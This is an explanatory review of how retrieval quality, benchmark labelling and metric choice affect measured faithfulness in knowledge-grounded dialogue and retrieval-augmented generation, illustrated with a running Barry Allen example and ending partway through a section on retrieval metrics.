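# Retrieval quality and faithfulness in knowledge-grounded dialogue

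## How grounded dialogue works and what faithfulness means

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is conversation in which a computer system's replies should be based on an outside body of knowledge, such as an encyclopedia, a company's help pages or a database of facts. It attracts interest because chatbots that run on a language model alone write fluently whether or not their facts are right. Giving the model relevant text when it answers provides it with facts to use and lets people check the answer against the source.

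Much of the research studies only the writing step. Experimenters give the model the gold knowledge, which is the sentence or passage that a human annotator marked as the right basis for the reply, and check whether the reply sticks to it. For example, *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (Daheim, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) explicitly leaves out retrieval and assumes that the annotated documents are available, so as to concentrate on faithful writing. A deployed system has no annotator and has to search, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step finds passages and a language model writes its answer with those passages in its input. Whatever the search returns, right or wrong, is called the retrieved knowledge.

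### One turn, step by step

Suppose a user has been chatting about Barry Allen, the police scientist who becomes the Flash in the comics, and then asks, "Which issue was he first in?"

A search engine can do little with "he". Many systems therefore begin with query rewriting, in which a language model turns the message into a question that stands alone: "Which comic issue did Barry Allen first appear in?" Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, tried sending the whole conversation to the search engine instead, and it often brought back the same passages over and over. The last message alone worked better, and a rewritten message better still. (For open-ended chat, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, had found that searching on the last turn alone did worse than searching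 on the whole context, so the best query probably depends on the kind of conversation and the search engine.)

Rewriting a user's question can introduce errors that are easy to miss. If the rewriter puts "the Flash" where the user meant Barry Allen, the search may return results about Jay Garrick, an earlier Flash who first appeared in 1940. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rewriter may also add a condition the user never set. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), which describes a system entered in a competition, notes that rewriting compresses the conversation and may omit context, so the system's later stages go back to the full history.

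The next step is the search, for which the builders have already cut the documents into passages. In MTRAG, these are 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and neighbouring passages overlap by 100 tokens. In a typical pipeline, an embedder turns the query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the retriever returns the passages whose vectors are closest to it. If the source is a database of facts, the search returns triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barry Allen, first appearance, Showcase #4). The search can fail because the collection doesn't contain the answer, because a cut between passages separates a date from the name it belongs to, or because the passage on Jay Garrick scores higher than the one on Barry Allen, with which it shares most of its vocabulary.

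A reranker, which is slower but more accurate than the retriever, then scores the candidates again, and only the best few go to the language model. Both MTRAG and the competition system pass on five, so the model never receives the right passage if it ranks sixth or lower.

Finally, the language model writes the reply from the question, the conversation, the selected passages and its instructions. It can overlook the right sentence, mix up two passages, or add something from its training.

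These errors can hide one another. Naveed and colleagues give the example of an imagined office chatbot. When asked about parental leave, it replies that the documents don't contain the answer. The logs show that the language model had received the passage with the number of days, although the reply makes it look as if retrieval failed. When asked what GDPR stands for, the same chatbot answers correctly, but only because the model learned the definition in training; the search failed to find it. Users will notice that search fault only when someone asks about a company procedure that no model could have learned in training.

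Real pipelines show the same pattern. In 1,500 runs of five open-source question-answering pipelines, Naveed and colleagues found at least one faulty stage in 37%, and more than a third of those faulty runs still ended in a correct answer. Of the 357 runs with wrong answers, 71% had a fault before the writing step. This doesn't prove that the earlier fault caused each wrong answer, but it is a reason not to assume that the writing step caused most of them. Performance also declines in multi-turn RAG, which *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) traces partly to the reformulated question and partly to evidence that goes missing across turns.

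### A formal definition of faithfulness

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, a dataset made by editing unsupported replies in an older collection of conversations, define faithfulness in the language of logic. Write K for the knowledge available at a given turn, as a list of sentences or facts, and u for the reply. Then u is faithful with respect to K if and only if

there is a non-empty subset Γ of K such that Γ ⊨ u.

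The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that if every sentence in Γ is true, the reply u must also be true. "Barry Allen first appeared in Showcase #4 (October 1956)" entails "Barry Allen was in a comic before 1960". It doesn't entail "Readers loved Barry Allen at once", though that may well be true. A hallucination is content that the named body of knowledge doesn't support.

The whole reply must follow from K, so one invented clause makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the reply is true, so a reply that repeats a falsehood in K is faithful. Because the reply only has to follow from *some* subset of K, adding text to K can never make a faithful reply unfaithful, but irrelevant passages still do harm by changing what the model writes.

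This definition handles contradictory knowledge poorly. If two sentences in K disagree, a reply that repeats either one is faithful. Read literally, the definition makes any reply faithful, because a subset of K can contain both sentences and, in classical logic, a contradiction entails everything. Human raters are unlikely to apply the definition that way, but it doesn't specify which of two conflicting sources a system should follow.

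An honest "I don't know" fits badly too, because no sentence about comics entails it. Dziri and colleagues still require their bot to admit ignorance when the knowledge lacks the answer, and then to continue the conversation using what the knowledge does contain. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the BEGIN benchmark, puts such replies in a separate "generic" category with greetings and small talk. Katsis and colleagues use a detector to find "I don't know" replies, then score each one 1 if the question was unanswerable and 0 if the passages held at least part of the answer.

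### Three standards and one example

Whether a reply is faithful depends on which knowledge it is compared with, the gold knowledge or the retrieved knowledge. A reply is correct if it is true and answers the question, whatever text the system had. When experimenters supply the gold sentence, the gold and the supplied knowledge are the same text, and if that sentence is true, a faithful reply is true as well. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) state this condition in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, where the aim is to be faithful to source documents "that we implicitly trust". When a search engine supplies the text, it may differ from the gold knowledge or be false, so a reply can meet one of these standards and fail another.

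The Flash question, which extends an example by Daheim and colleagues, illustrates this. The gold sentence is "Barry Allen, the second Flash, first appeared in Showcase #4 (October 1956)", which is true. The system might receive that sentence alone, or a long encyclopedia article that contains it but also covers Jay Garrick's debut, artists' names and film plots. It might instead receive a fan page with the same sentence but the wrong month, November, or the search might return nothing. In each case, the system could reply "He first appeared in Showcase #4, from October 1956" or give the same reply with November.

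| Knowledge supplied | Month in the reply | Faithful to gold? | Faithful to retrieved? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold sentence | October | yes | yes | yes |
| Gold sentence | November | no | no | no |
| Long article | October | yes | yes | yes |
| Long article | November | no | no | no |
| Wrong fan page | October | yes | no | yes |
| Wrong fan page | November | no | yes | no |
| Nothing | October | yes | no | yes |
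| Nothing | November | no | no | no |

When the system retrieves the fan page, the November reply is faithful to the retrieved text but false. The October reply is true, but nothing the system retrieved supports it, so the date came from the model's memory or from luck. A user who only wants the date is better off with the October reply. A company that has told its chatbot to answer strictly from approved documents would have to count that reply as a failure, and would have good reason to worry that the model's memory might be wrong on the next question.

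The long article leads to the same verdicts as the gold sentence, as the subset rule predicts. But suppose the reply adds, correctly, that Carmine Infantino drew the issue. The article credits him, so the longer reply is faithful to the retrieved knowledge. It is unfaithful to the gold sentence, which doesn't mention an artist. Scoring against the gold sentence would mark down a good answer because the annotator picked one sentence when others would have served.

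Published studies use the same words for these different standards. Shuster and colleagues had human raters judge "hallucination" by whether some of the output was factually incorrect, which measures correctness. BEGIN counts a reply as not attributable whenever the evidence fails to support it, even if the reply is true. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

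Some researchers, including Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use "faithfulness" to mean that the model relied on the document it cites. A model may state that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then cite a document that happens to agree. The document supports the statement but had no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations. Checking a reply against its source can't reveal post-rationalization, because the output looks the same either way. Detecting it requires changing the documents or looking inside the model. From here on, "faithfulness" means that the source supports the reply, as in the FaithDial definition.

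### How researchers measure faithfulness

The measures that need the least computation count shared words. Shuster and colleagues introduced Knowledge F1, which compares the model's reply with the gold knowledge, the text that the human speaker used when writing the original reply. It uses the gold knowledge even when the model had only retrieved passages to work from. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the reply's words that occur in the knowledge) and recall (the share of the knowledge's words that occur in the reply), which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts.

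In the Flash example, the gold sentence has 12 words, counting every word and ignoring punctuation. The reply "He first appeared in Showcase #4 (October 1956)" has 8 words, 7 of which match, so it scores 0.70. Changing October to November makes the reply false but only lowers the score to 0.60. The paraphrase "His debut came in the fourth issue of Showcase, in late 1956" is faithful and true, but it scores 0.33, far below the false reply.

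In the BEGIN study, Dziri and colleagues found that every word-overlap and similarity measure they tested gave higher average scores to unsupported replies that copied a lot of wording than to supported replies that paraphrased. Even human replies score poorly on Knowledge F1. Those in Wizard of Wikipedia, a large collection of conversations grounded in Wikipedia, scored 35.9 out of 100 against the knowledge their writers had used, and those in a collection about films scored 5.2. Rashkin and colleagues use a related measure, lexical precision, and note that dropping the word "not" reverses a reply's meaning but leaves its score high.

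Entailment classifiers are designed to compare the meaning of two texts. They are trained to judge whether the second text follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Rashkin and colleagues merge the last two outcomes, since an unsupported reply is a failure whether or not it contradicts anything. A related method, Q², generates questions from the reply, looks for answers in the knowledge, and compares them with the answers in the reply. None of the entailment classifiers in the BEGIN study scored above 46% F1 at sorting replies into supported, unsupported and generic, while individual human annotators matched the majority verdict with over 95% precision.

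A classifier trained on dialogue can do better, but it may miss hallucinations from a model trained on the same data. Dziri and colleagues trained a "critic" on the FaithDial edits, with the edited replies among its faithful examples, and then trained a dialogue model on the same edited replies. The critic flagged 4.3% of that model's output as unfaithful, while human raters found hallucinations in 23.2% of a sample. The gap was much smaller for the same kind of model trained on the unedited conversations, where the critic flagged 46.5% and the raters 55.8%. The likeliest explanation is that the critic had partly learned to recognize the style of edited replies, and the dialogue model had learned to imitate that style. Dziri and colleagues also suspect that Q² is weak on partial hallucinations, where most of a reply has support but one piece doesn't.

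Language models now do much of this judging. The best-known recipe is the faithfulness score of Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*. A language model first breaks the answer into short statements. It then decides, for each statement, whether the retrieved context supports it. The score is

F = supported statements ÷ all statements.

The November reply makes two statements: that Barry Allen first appeared in Showcase #4, and that the issue dates from November 1956. It scores 0.5 against the gold sentence, which supports only one of them, and 1.0 against the fan page, which supports both. Because the score is a fraction, it is also less strict than the formal definition. A reply with nine supported statements and one dangerous fabrication still scores 0.9.

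Es and colleagues report that the score agreed with human annotators in 95% of comparisons. The test was an easy one, though. It used 50 Wikipedia pages, and each comparison set an answer written with the page against an answer written without it. Later checks are harder and give a mixed picture:

- *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had two experts rate 50 answers and found strong agreement with a GPT-5.1 judge, which was slightly more generous than either of them (by 0.019 and 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1).
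- *Averaging Bias* (2026) checked judges sentence by sentence on summaries. They disagreed with a human annotator on roughly 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the judge and the benchmark.
- *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a judge that marked down reasonable inferences because the source didn't state them outright, and gave top marks to replies that merely echoed the source's topic. That is the old weakness of word overlap again, in a much more capable instrument.

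Scores with the same name can also measure different things. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) used a different toolkit, DeepEval, on medical questions. With no retrieved text, the system got a faithfulness score of 0.978, higher than with any of the five search methods, because an empty context contains nothing for an answer to contradict. The Es formula would give a factual answer zero in that case, and the formal definition would class it as unfaithful because it requires a non-empty subset. Answer relevancy, which measures whether the reply addresses the question, was only 0.287 without retrieval, against 0.658 or more with it. The same model wrote and judged the answers, which is another reason for caution. Even a sound faithfulness score measures only one of several qualities. Katsis and colleagues found that the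 Es score tracked human ratings of faithfulness well but had almost no correlation (0.01) with which reply people preferred.

Human ratings remain the reference point for faithfulness. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a rating procedure called Attributable to Identified Sources. Raters first see the reply and the conversation without the source, and decide whether they can tell what the reply means. "He was 25 years old" passes only if the conversation makes clear who "he" is and when he was that age. Raters then see the source, P, and decide whether it would be accurate to say "According to P" followed by the reply with its meaning spelled out in full. The order matters because raters who can see the source tend to fill gaps in a vague reply without noticing.

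The procedure deliberately ignores the quality of the source, so the November reply passes when checked against the fan page. Raters can also be lenient. On one set of conversational questions, trained annotators agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well with two experts (0.54, on 50 examples). Many of the disagreements were about names. One reply said that John Mayer created a charity, but the matching sentence in the source named the founder only as "mayer"; the annotators accepted the reply, and the experts did not. The same leniency would miss a real error about the Flash, a name that two heroes share.

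### Noise and length

Noise is supplied knowledge that doesn't help with the current turn, because it is irrelevant, misleading or false. Whether something is noise depends on the question. Jay Garrick's debut is noise when the user asks about Barry Allen, but it is the answer when the user asks who came before him. A distractor is a noisy passage that resembles the right one closely enough to mislead the model, as the fan page does. Length is how much text the model receives.

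Length and noise can vary separately. The fan page is as short as the gold sentence but contains only the error. A summary of Barry Allen's whole career might need twenty pages, all relevant and with hardly any noise. The context relevance score of Es and colleagues reflects the proportion of noise but not length. It divides the number of sentences needed for the answer by the number supplied, so one useful sentence out of two scores the same as fifty out of a hundred.

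In practice, length and noise (irrelevant text) usually increase together. One MTRAG test condition gives the model the one or two reference passages that annotators marked as relevant, plus enough search results to bring the total to five. This adds both length and noise, so either could cause a drop in answer quality. An experimenter can change noise alone fairly easily by swapping a relevant passage for an irrelevant one of the same length. Changing length alone is harder because almost any filler is noise by definition. The experimenter can add filler too bland to mislead, repeat the useful text, or ask a question that requires all of the text.

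The length of the knowledge can also affect how well automatic measures work. In the BEGIN study, they worked best on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the knowledge averages 27 words. On two other collections, with averages of 215 and 271 words, they gave supported and unsupported replies nearly identical scores. Those collections also differ in subject and style, so length may not be the only reason. Still, if a faithfulness score falls as the knowledge gets longer, either the model or the measure may have become worse, the model at staying faithful or the measure at recognising support.

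## Knowledge chosen by people and knowledge extracted automatically in dialogue benchmarks

Wizard of Wikipedia and the two collections with longer knowledge also differ in how their builders matched knowledge to replies. Researchers use these matches as labels for training models and scoring replies. In some benchmarks, a person read a text and wrote a reply from it. In others, someone wrote the reply from something else, and a program picked the text afterwards. Automatic labels cost very little, but scores based on them depend on whether the program picked the right text.

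### How six benchmarks obtained their knowledge

In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) had pairs of crowdworkers chat about topics such as Gouda cheese and bowling. One worker in each pair, the "wizard", could read Wikipedia. Before each of the wizard's turns, a simple word-matching search engine used the last two messages to find relevant articles. It showed the wizard the opening paragraphs of the best matches, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the conversation's topic. The wizard clicked on the sentence most relevant to the reply they had in mind, or on "no sentence used", and then wrote the reply. The wizard could select only one sentence per turn.

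Wizards could choose only from what the search engine had retrieved, so this human choice depends on an automatic one. It is also partly a matter of taste. Dinan and colleagues' best model for predicting the wizard's choice matched it 25.5% of the time on topics seen in training, compared with 2.7% for random guessing. Some of the mismatched sentences would probably have served just as well.

CMU_DoG and TopicalChat give the speakers much more to read. In CMU_DoG, two people discuss a film, and at least one of them can see a document about it. In TopicalChat, the partners receive a set of short texts on several subjects. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton et al., 2022) reports that the knowledge for one reply averages 215 words in CMU_DoG and 300 in TopicalChat. A speaker may have used only one line of these texts, or none.

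OpenDialKG, which Moon and colleagues released in 2019, uses a knowledge graph (a network of triples) instead of text. A speaker sees facts linked to whatever the partner has mentioned, picks some, and writes a reply using them. If the partner brings up the film *Nights in Rodanthe*, the speaker might choose (Nights in Rodanthe, cast member, Diane Lane) and reply that Diane Lane is wonderful in it, although the triple shows only that she is in the cast.

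MTRAG's setup comes closest to a working product. Its 13 annotators chatted with a live RAG system that fetched passages and drafted a reply after each question. The annotator removed irrelevant passages, searched for missing ones and fixed the draft, which needed changes on 92% of turns. One conversation took 30 to 60 minutes. Katsis and colleagues warn that the labels may favour Elser, the search engine they used, and that annotators very likely missed some relevant passages. The follow-up benchmark *MTRAG-UN* (2026), with 666 tasks, carries a similar warning about its few annotators, its search engine and the model that drafted the replies.

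| Benchmark | Unit of knowledge | Who or what chose it | Typical length | Reply written from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Sentence | The wizard, from search results | 27 words | Yes, loosely |
| CMU_DoG | Section of a film document | The designers; speakers used it as they liked | 215 words | In part |
| TopicalChat | Set of passages | The designers; speakers used it as they liked | 300 words | In part |
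| OpenDialKG | Triple, or a chain of them | The speaker, from a knowledge graph | A few words per triple | Yes, with free chat around it |
| FaithDial | Sentence | The original wizard | 27 words | Yes; editors rewrote replies to fit it |
| MTRAG | Passage | A search engine, then an annotator | Up to 512 tokens; 2.8 passages per answerable question | Yes; a model drafted and a person repaired |

### Human replies that go beyond their knowledge

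People who write with a text in front of them often add things it doesn't contain. Dziri and colleagues had two linguists check 200 human replies from each of three benchmarks against the knowledge the speaker had seen. In all three, more than 60% of the replies contained something unsupported.

| Human replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU_DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
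| Partly unsupported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| *All unsupported* | *62.0%* | *66.5%* | *63.9%* |
| Supported | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Supported, but a poor answer to the partner | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Generic ("Sounds good") | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The samples are small, but the linguists agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia, where 1 is perfect). In a larger check of 4,000 replies from that benchmark, trained crowdworkers found an even higher share unsupported, 74.4%.

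The audit counts any opinion, feeling or personal experience as unsupported, and such remarks made up between 51% and 62% of the hallucinations, depending on the benchmark, so the hallucination figures don't mean that people were mostly telling falsehoods. One wizard, given a sentence that defines surfing, replied "I absolutely love to surf", which is a normal thing to say in a chat. Another change in the same conversation is more worrying and easier to miss. The knowledge provided was that waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the ocean, but the wizard wrote that they occur mainly in the Pacific.

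Unsupported reference replies cause two problems. Some common metrics give higher scores to replies that resemble the human one, so a reply that invents a love of surfing may outscore one that keeps to the text. Models trained on unsupported replies also learn to produce them. After training on Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2, an early language model, produced unsupported replies 81.2% of the time, well above the 62.0% that the linguists found in the human replies. CTRL, a model built to stay close to the knowledge it is given, did so 36.0% of the time. But another 42.0% of its replies were supported but uncooperative, mostly because it copied large chunks of the knowledge without answering its partner.

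Dziri and colleagues made FaithDial by repairing the reference replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. They dropped the conversations that had no gold sentence, took 5,649 of the others that the wizard's partner had started, and hired crowdworkers to edit them. Workers first judged whether a reply followed from its gold sentence. If it didn't, they replaced the unsupported part with something the sentence did support, in fresh wording because the rules forbade copying. They also gave generic replies some content and made uncooperative ones fit the conversation. Workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. They also had to change 28.1% of the partner's messages to fit the edited replies. For example, a question about the wizard's favourite surfing spot makes no sense once the wizard has said it is a bot. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of the original replies.

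FaithDial's editors changed the replies from Wizard of Wikipedia but kept the knowledge sentences. A person had picked each sentence to go with the original reply, so it may have little to do with what the partner asked. In the surfing conversation, when the partner asks "Do you surf?", the bot in the edited version explains that it can't and then defines a surfer. FaithDial is therefore useful for studying whether a model can stick to the information in a given sentence, but less informative about whether that sentence was worth retrieving.

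### Cutting film documents down to one sentence

In *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed K-DIAL, a method that adds layers to a language model to help it express the facts it receives. They tested it on Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU_DoG. Because CMU_DoG's film documents are much longer, they split the documents into sentences and kept the most relevant one for each reply, which made the knowledge about the same length in both benchmarks.

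Splitting a document into sentences can remove context they need. "He dies in the final scene" is useless without the paragraph that identifies "he". Selecting a sentence automatically is riskier. If a program measures relevance to the conversation so far, it may pick a sentence that the speaker never used. Comparing sentences with the human reply finds the right one more often, but a deployed system can't do this because its reply doesn't exist yet. Both methods always select a sentence, even when the speaker only wrote that they had liked the film. Both also discard the other sentences, so a reply that combined two sentences is no longer fully supported.

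The audit of human replies sets a rough upper limit on how good such labels can be. In CMU_DoG, the knowledge supported only 20.3% of the replies, including the uncooperative ones. If a passage doesn't support a reply, no single sentence in it can. Even a perfect selector could therefore find a supporting sentence for only about one reply in five, unless the missing support lies elsewhere in the film's document.

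### Turning sentences into tuples

Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Knowledge Plug-and-Play Test Bed for Open-domain Dialogue Generation*, carried out a more elaborate conversion with six steps. They wanted to know whether a trained dialogue model can use a kind of knowledge that appears only after training, which required knowledge from several sources. They therefore built Ms.WoW by replacing the Wizard of Wikipedia sentences with tuples, which are like triples but can have more fields, such as time and place.

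1. The first source is OPIEC, a large set of tuples that a program had extracted from Wikipedia. To find the tuples for a given sentence, Li and colleagues compare it with OPIEC's source sentences from the same article. They turn both sentences into vectors, a and b, and accept a match if the cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), is above 0.9, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. They can't insist on identical wording because the two projects used different snapshots of Wikipedia. But sentences that differ only in a year or a name can have very similar vectors, so a tuple may carry a fact from another version of the article.
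2. For the second source, a parser works out who did what, when and where in each sentence, and templates turn its output into tuples. The templates fit few sentences, and under 5% of the tuples in the training set come from this step.
3. The third source is Wikidata, a public database of triples. A program finds the names and noun phrases in the sentence, links each to its likeliest Wikidata entry, and fetches the triples that mention those entries. It keeps a triple only if both its subject and its object match the sentence. A wrong link can bring in facts about a namesake. The program also doesn't check whether the sentence states the *relation* between the two.
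4. Next comes a test of coverage. If the tuples together contain more than 60% of the sentence's content words, they replace it. Otherwise the original sentence stays, as a fourth source. Almost 40% of the content words can therefore disappear, and a word count can't tell whether the lost words carried the main point.
5. To remove repetition, an algorithm looks for the smallest group of tuples that covers the same words. It may drop a tuple whose words all occur elsewhere, although only that tuple said how they were connected.
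6. Finally, the same algorithm looks for the tuples that best cover the words of the human reply, and these become the gold tuples. On average, a turn in the training set has 13.8 tuples, of which 1.55 are gold.

An example from Li and colleagues illustrates several of these problems. The original sentences say that PepsiCo began in 1965 with the merger of the Pepsi-Cola Company and Frito-Lay, and later bought Tropicana and Quaker Oats. The wizard's reply gives the year and mentions the merger. One gold tuple records that PepsiCo formed in 1965, but another records that Quaker Oats added the Gatorade brand to the portfolio, which has nothing to do with the reply. The second tuple was probably labeled gold because the word "company" occurs in both the tuple and the reply.

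None of the tuples in the example, gold or not, records the merger. The closest is (Frito-Lay, parent organization, PepsiCo), which is true but describes a different relation. The wizard's reply is therefore faithful to the original text but not to the tuples that replaced it.

Li and colleagues tested the conversion by training BART, a small language model, on both versions. The replies resembled the human ones about equally well, with an F1 of 0.264 when the model received all the tuples and 0.265 when it received the original sentences. Without any knowledge, the score was 0.207. This is decent evidence that the tuples keep much of the useful content on average, but it can't show that a particular label is right, and the human replies used for comparison are mostly unsupported. With gold knowledge only, the tuples did slightly better than the sentences (0.321 against 0.317), possibly because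 the algorithm had picked them by looking at the reply. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as clean but acknowledge that the tuples inherit noise from sources that no human annotator checked.

### Conversations that a model wrote

A model can also write the whole conversation, both questions and replies. Katsis and colleagues generated 200 synthetic conversations, called MTRAG-S, from the documents behind MTRAG to compare with their 110 human-made ones.

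The synthetic conversations drew on an average of 4.6 different passages each, against 16.9 in the human-made set, although they weren't much shorter (5.9 turns against 7.7). A single synthetic question had 4.1 relevant passages on average, so nearly the same few passages must have been relevant throughout a conversation. The synthetic questions were longer, at 13.7 words against 8.6, and may have been more explicit. Katsis and colleagues also had trouble getting the model to write unanswerable questions, because the documents usually contained at least part of the answer. When they asked for longer conversations, the questions became repetitive and the replies more prone to hallucination.

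Katsis and colleagues compared five language models from 2024, and all five got higher faithfulness scores on the synthetic set than on the human one, both on the Es score and on a second measure based on similarity of meaning. They suggest that the difference may come from quirks in how the model that generated the synthetic data worked, a failure to reproduce the features that make the human set hard, or biases in the automatic measures.

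Their detailed results support the second reason. On the human-made set, a model scores zero for answering an unanswerable question, and most models often answered such questions. The middle column of this table leaves out questions that the passages answer only partly or not at all.

| Es faithfulness score | Human-made, all questions | Human-made, fully answerable | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
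| Command-R+ | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For four of the five models, the gap shrinks to 0.04 or less. The comparison is rough because the synthetic set may still contain some questions without a full answer, but it suggests that much of the difference comes from which questions the sets include. Mixtral 8×22B remains 0.11 behind. It also generated the synthetic conversations, so it may do better with questions and earlier replies in its own style.

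### Missing labels and the distance from real use

A benchmark may label a document as relevant to a question when it doesn't support an answer, or fail to label one that does. In the second case, a system that retrieves the document loses credit for a good result.

In *MTR-SUITE*, Ruan, Abudula and colleagues (2026) looked for both errors in six conversational benchmarks other than those in the first table. Nobody can read a whole collection for every question, so they showed seven language models the marked document among similar search results and asked which one best answered the question. If the models preferred another document, the benchmark had probably missed it. Human reviewers then checked 300 documents that the models had flagged as relevant and the benchmarks had not, and found that 98% answered the question in full. The flags were therefore reliable, but the 98% doesn't measure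 how many questions in each benchmark have missing labels.

Human annotators and automatic extraction both sometimes mark the wrong passage as support for an answer. In QReCC, a human-annotated benchmark, a user asks about the types of irregular heartbeat. The marked passage discusses causes, while an unmarked one lists the types. An annotator who starts from one document can't know what the others contain. The worst case that Ruan and colleagues describe comes from CORAL, which was generated automatically from Wikipedia's headings and references. It pairs a question about the geology of planets outside the solar system with a passage about the DOI system for identifying publications. CORAL takes its documents from each article's references, so a DOI link in a citation may have caused the error. After Ruan and colleagues contacted CORAL's builders, they released a corrected version, which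 scored better but still below the older human-annotated benchmarks.

Ruan and colleagues also describe how these benchmarks differ from real use:

- Replies in the five older benchmarks average between 9 and 36 tokens. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with real chatbots, they average about 464. A search engine that reads the conversation so far has far more text to get through in real use.
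- In a 2002 study of people searching for information, they changed topic about every two turns. Most benchmarks contain only gentle shifts between related topics, whereas real users often start on something unrelated in the same chat window.
- When a question is ambiguous, human annotators tend to ask what the user meant. Deployed chatbots more often guess and answer at length, so a wrong guess stays in the conversation and can mislead the next search.

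Ruan and colleagues built MTR-Bench to close these gaps. Language models wrote it for about half a cent per conversation, while crowdworkers were paid $1.50 to $2.00 for an older benchmark. The judging models rated its quality at 4.7 to 4.9 out of 5, against 2.1 to 4.1 for the other six. Language models may overrate text that language models wrote, although the judges' scores did track human ratings fairly well. One sample conversation in the paper contains an arithmetic error, giving 1969 as three years after 1967. The benchmark also differs from the paper's own description of real use: its replies are shorter, averaging 87 tokens, and its conversations cover more topics, averaging 5.7 in eight turns.

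### What a low score on extracted knowledge can mean

A model's low score on a benchmark with automatic labels may reflect incorrect knowledge rather than an unfaithful model. Xue and colleagues attribute inconsistent replies to the model, assuming that the knowledge is correct. They list this assumption among the limitations of their work, and their results give some reason to doubt it.

GPT-2 Large without any of the paper's improvements had a Knowledge F1 of 68.5 on Wizard of Wikipedia, where a person had chosen the knowledge sentence, and 51.4 on CMU_DoG, where the conversion had extracted it automatically. Q² fell from 76.1 to 57.8. Human raters, however, judged 65% of the model's replies factually correct on Wizard of Wikipedia and 69% on CMU_DoG. They also rated all three improved versions higher on CMU_DoG. These small differences could be chance, since there were only 100 replies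 per benchmark for each version, and the raters may have been judging whether replies were true rather than whether the knowledge sentence supported them. Still, their ratings did not show the large drop found in the automatic scores.

Ms.WoW allows a more direct test because it pairs the same conversations with two versions of the knowledge. For BART, the overlap between the reply and the gold knowledge fell from 0.446 with the original sentences to 0.404 with the tuples. For Vicuna-13B, a larger model that was not trained on these conversations, overlap rose from 0.062 to 0.172. This rise suggests that the tuples do more than expose unfaithful models. Overlap also depends on how the knowledge is worded, which the conversion changed.

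The effect of a bad label depends on what the model received. If the model saw the full text but the experimenter scores its replies against an extracted sentence, a bad label makes supported replies count as hallucinations. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are unsupported by the full text, and 30% of the rest rely on a sentence the extraction left out. The measured hallucination rate is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37, nearly four times the true rate.

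If the model received only the extracted sentence, as in K-DIAL, an unsupported reply is unfaithful to the knowledge supplied, but a poorly chosen sentence may still be the cause. When the sentence doesn't fit the question, the model can say little without adding something, and training on thousands of mismatched pairs teaches it to ignore the sentence. Such a result shows how the model behaves with poor knowledge, and the model may do much better with the right sentence.

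A simple check is to score the human replies against the same labels. When Shuster and colleagues did this with the original knowledge, Knowledge F1 was about seven times higher on Wizard of Wikipedia than on the film conversations. The linguists in the audit, who read for meaning, found support for 32.7% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia and 20.3% in the film conversations. The people discussing films did stray further from their texts, but the difference was much smaller than the F1 scores suggest.

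## Why the exact sentence or triple is hard to retrieve

Good search engines miss many of the gold passages in conversational benchmarks, the ones annotators marked for each reply. The annotator has already read the passage, while the engine has to find it from the conversation alone, among what may be hundreds of thousands of others. Some of these misses leave the language model without the answer, but in others the engine found the answer in a passage that nobody had marked.

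### How well search engines do

Recall@k is the share of relevant passages that appear among the first k results. If annotators marked two passages as relevant and one is in the top five, recall@5 is 0.5. The passage's position within the top five doesn't affect the score.

A second measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), also rewards a search engine for ranking relevant passages high. MTRAG counts each passage as either relevant (rel = 1) or irrelevant (rel = 0), so the formula is

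DCG@k = Σ relᵢ ÷ log₂(i + 1), summed over ranks i = 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ the highest DCG@k that any ordering could reach.

Suppose a question has two relevant passages. The best ordering puts them first and second, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. An engine that puts them fourth and fifth gets 0.43 + 0.39 = 0.82, so its nDCG@5 is 0.50. Recall@5 is 1.0 in both cases.

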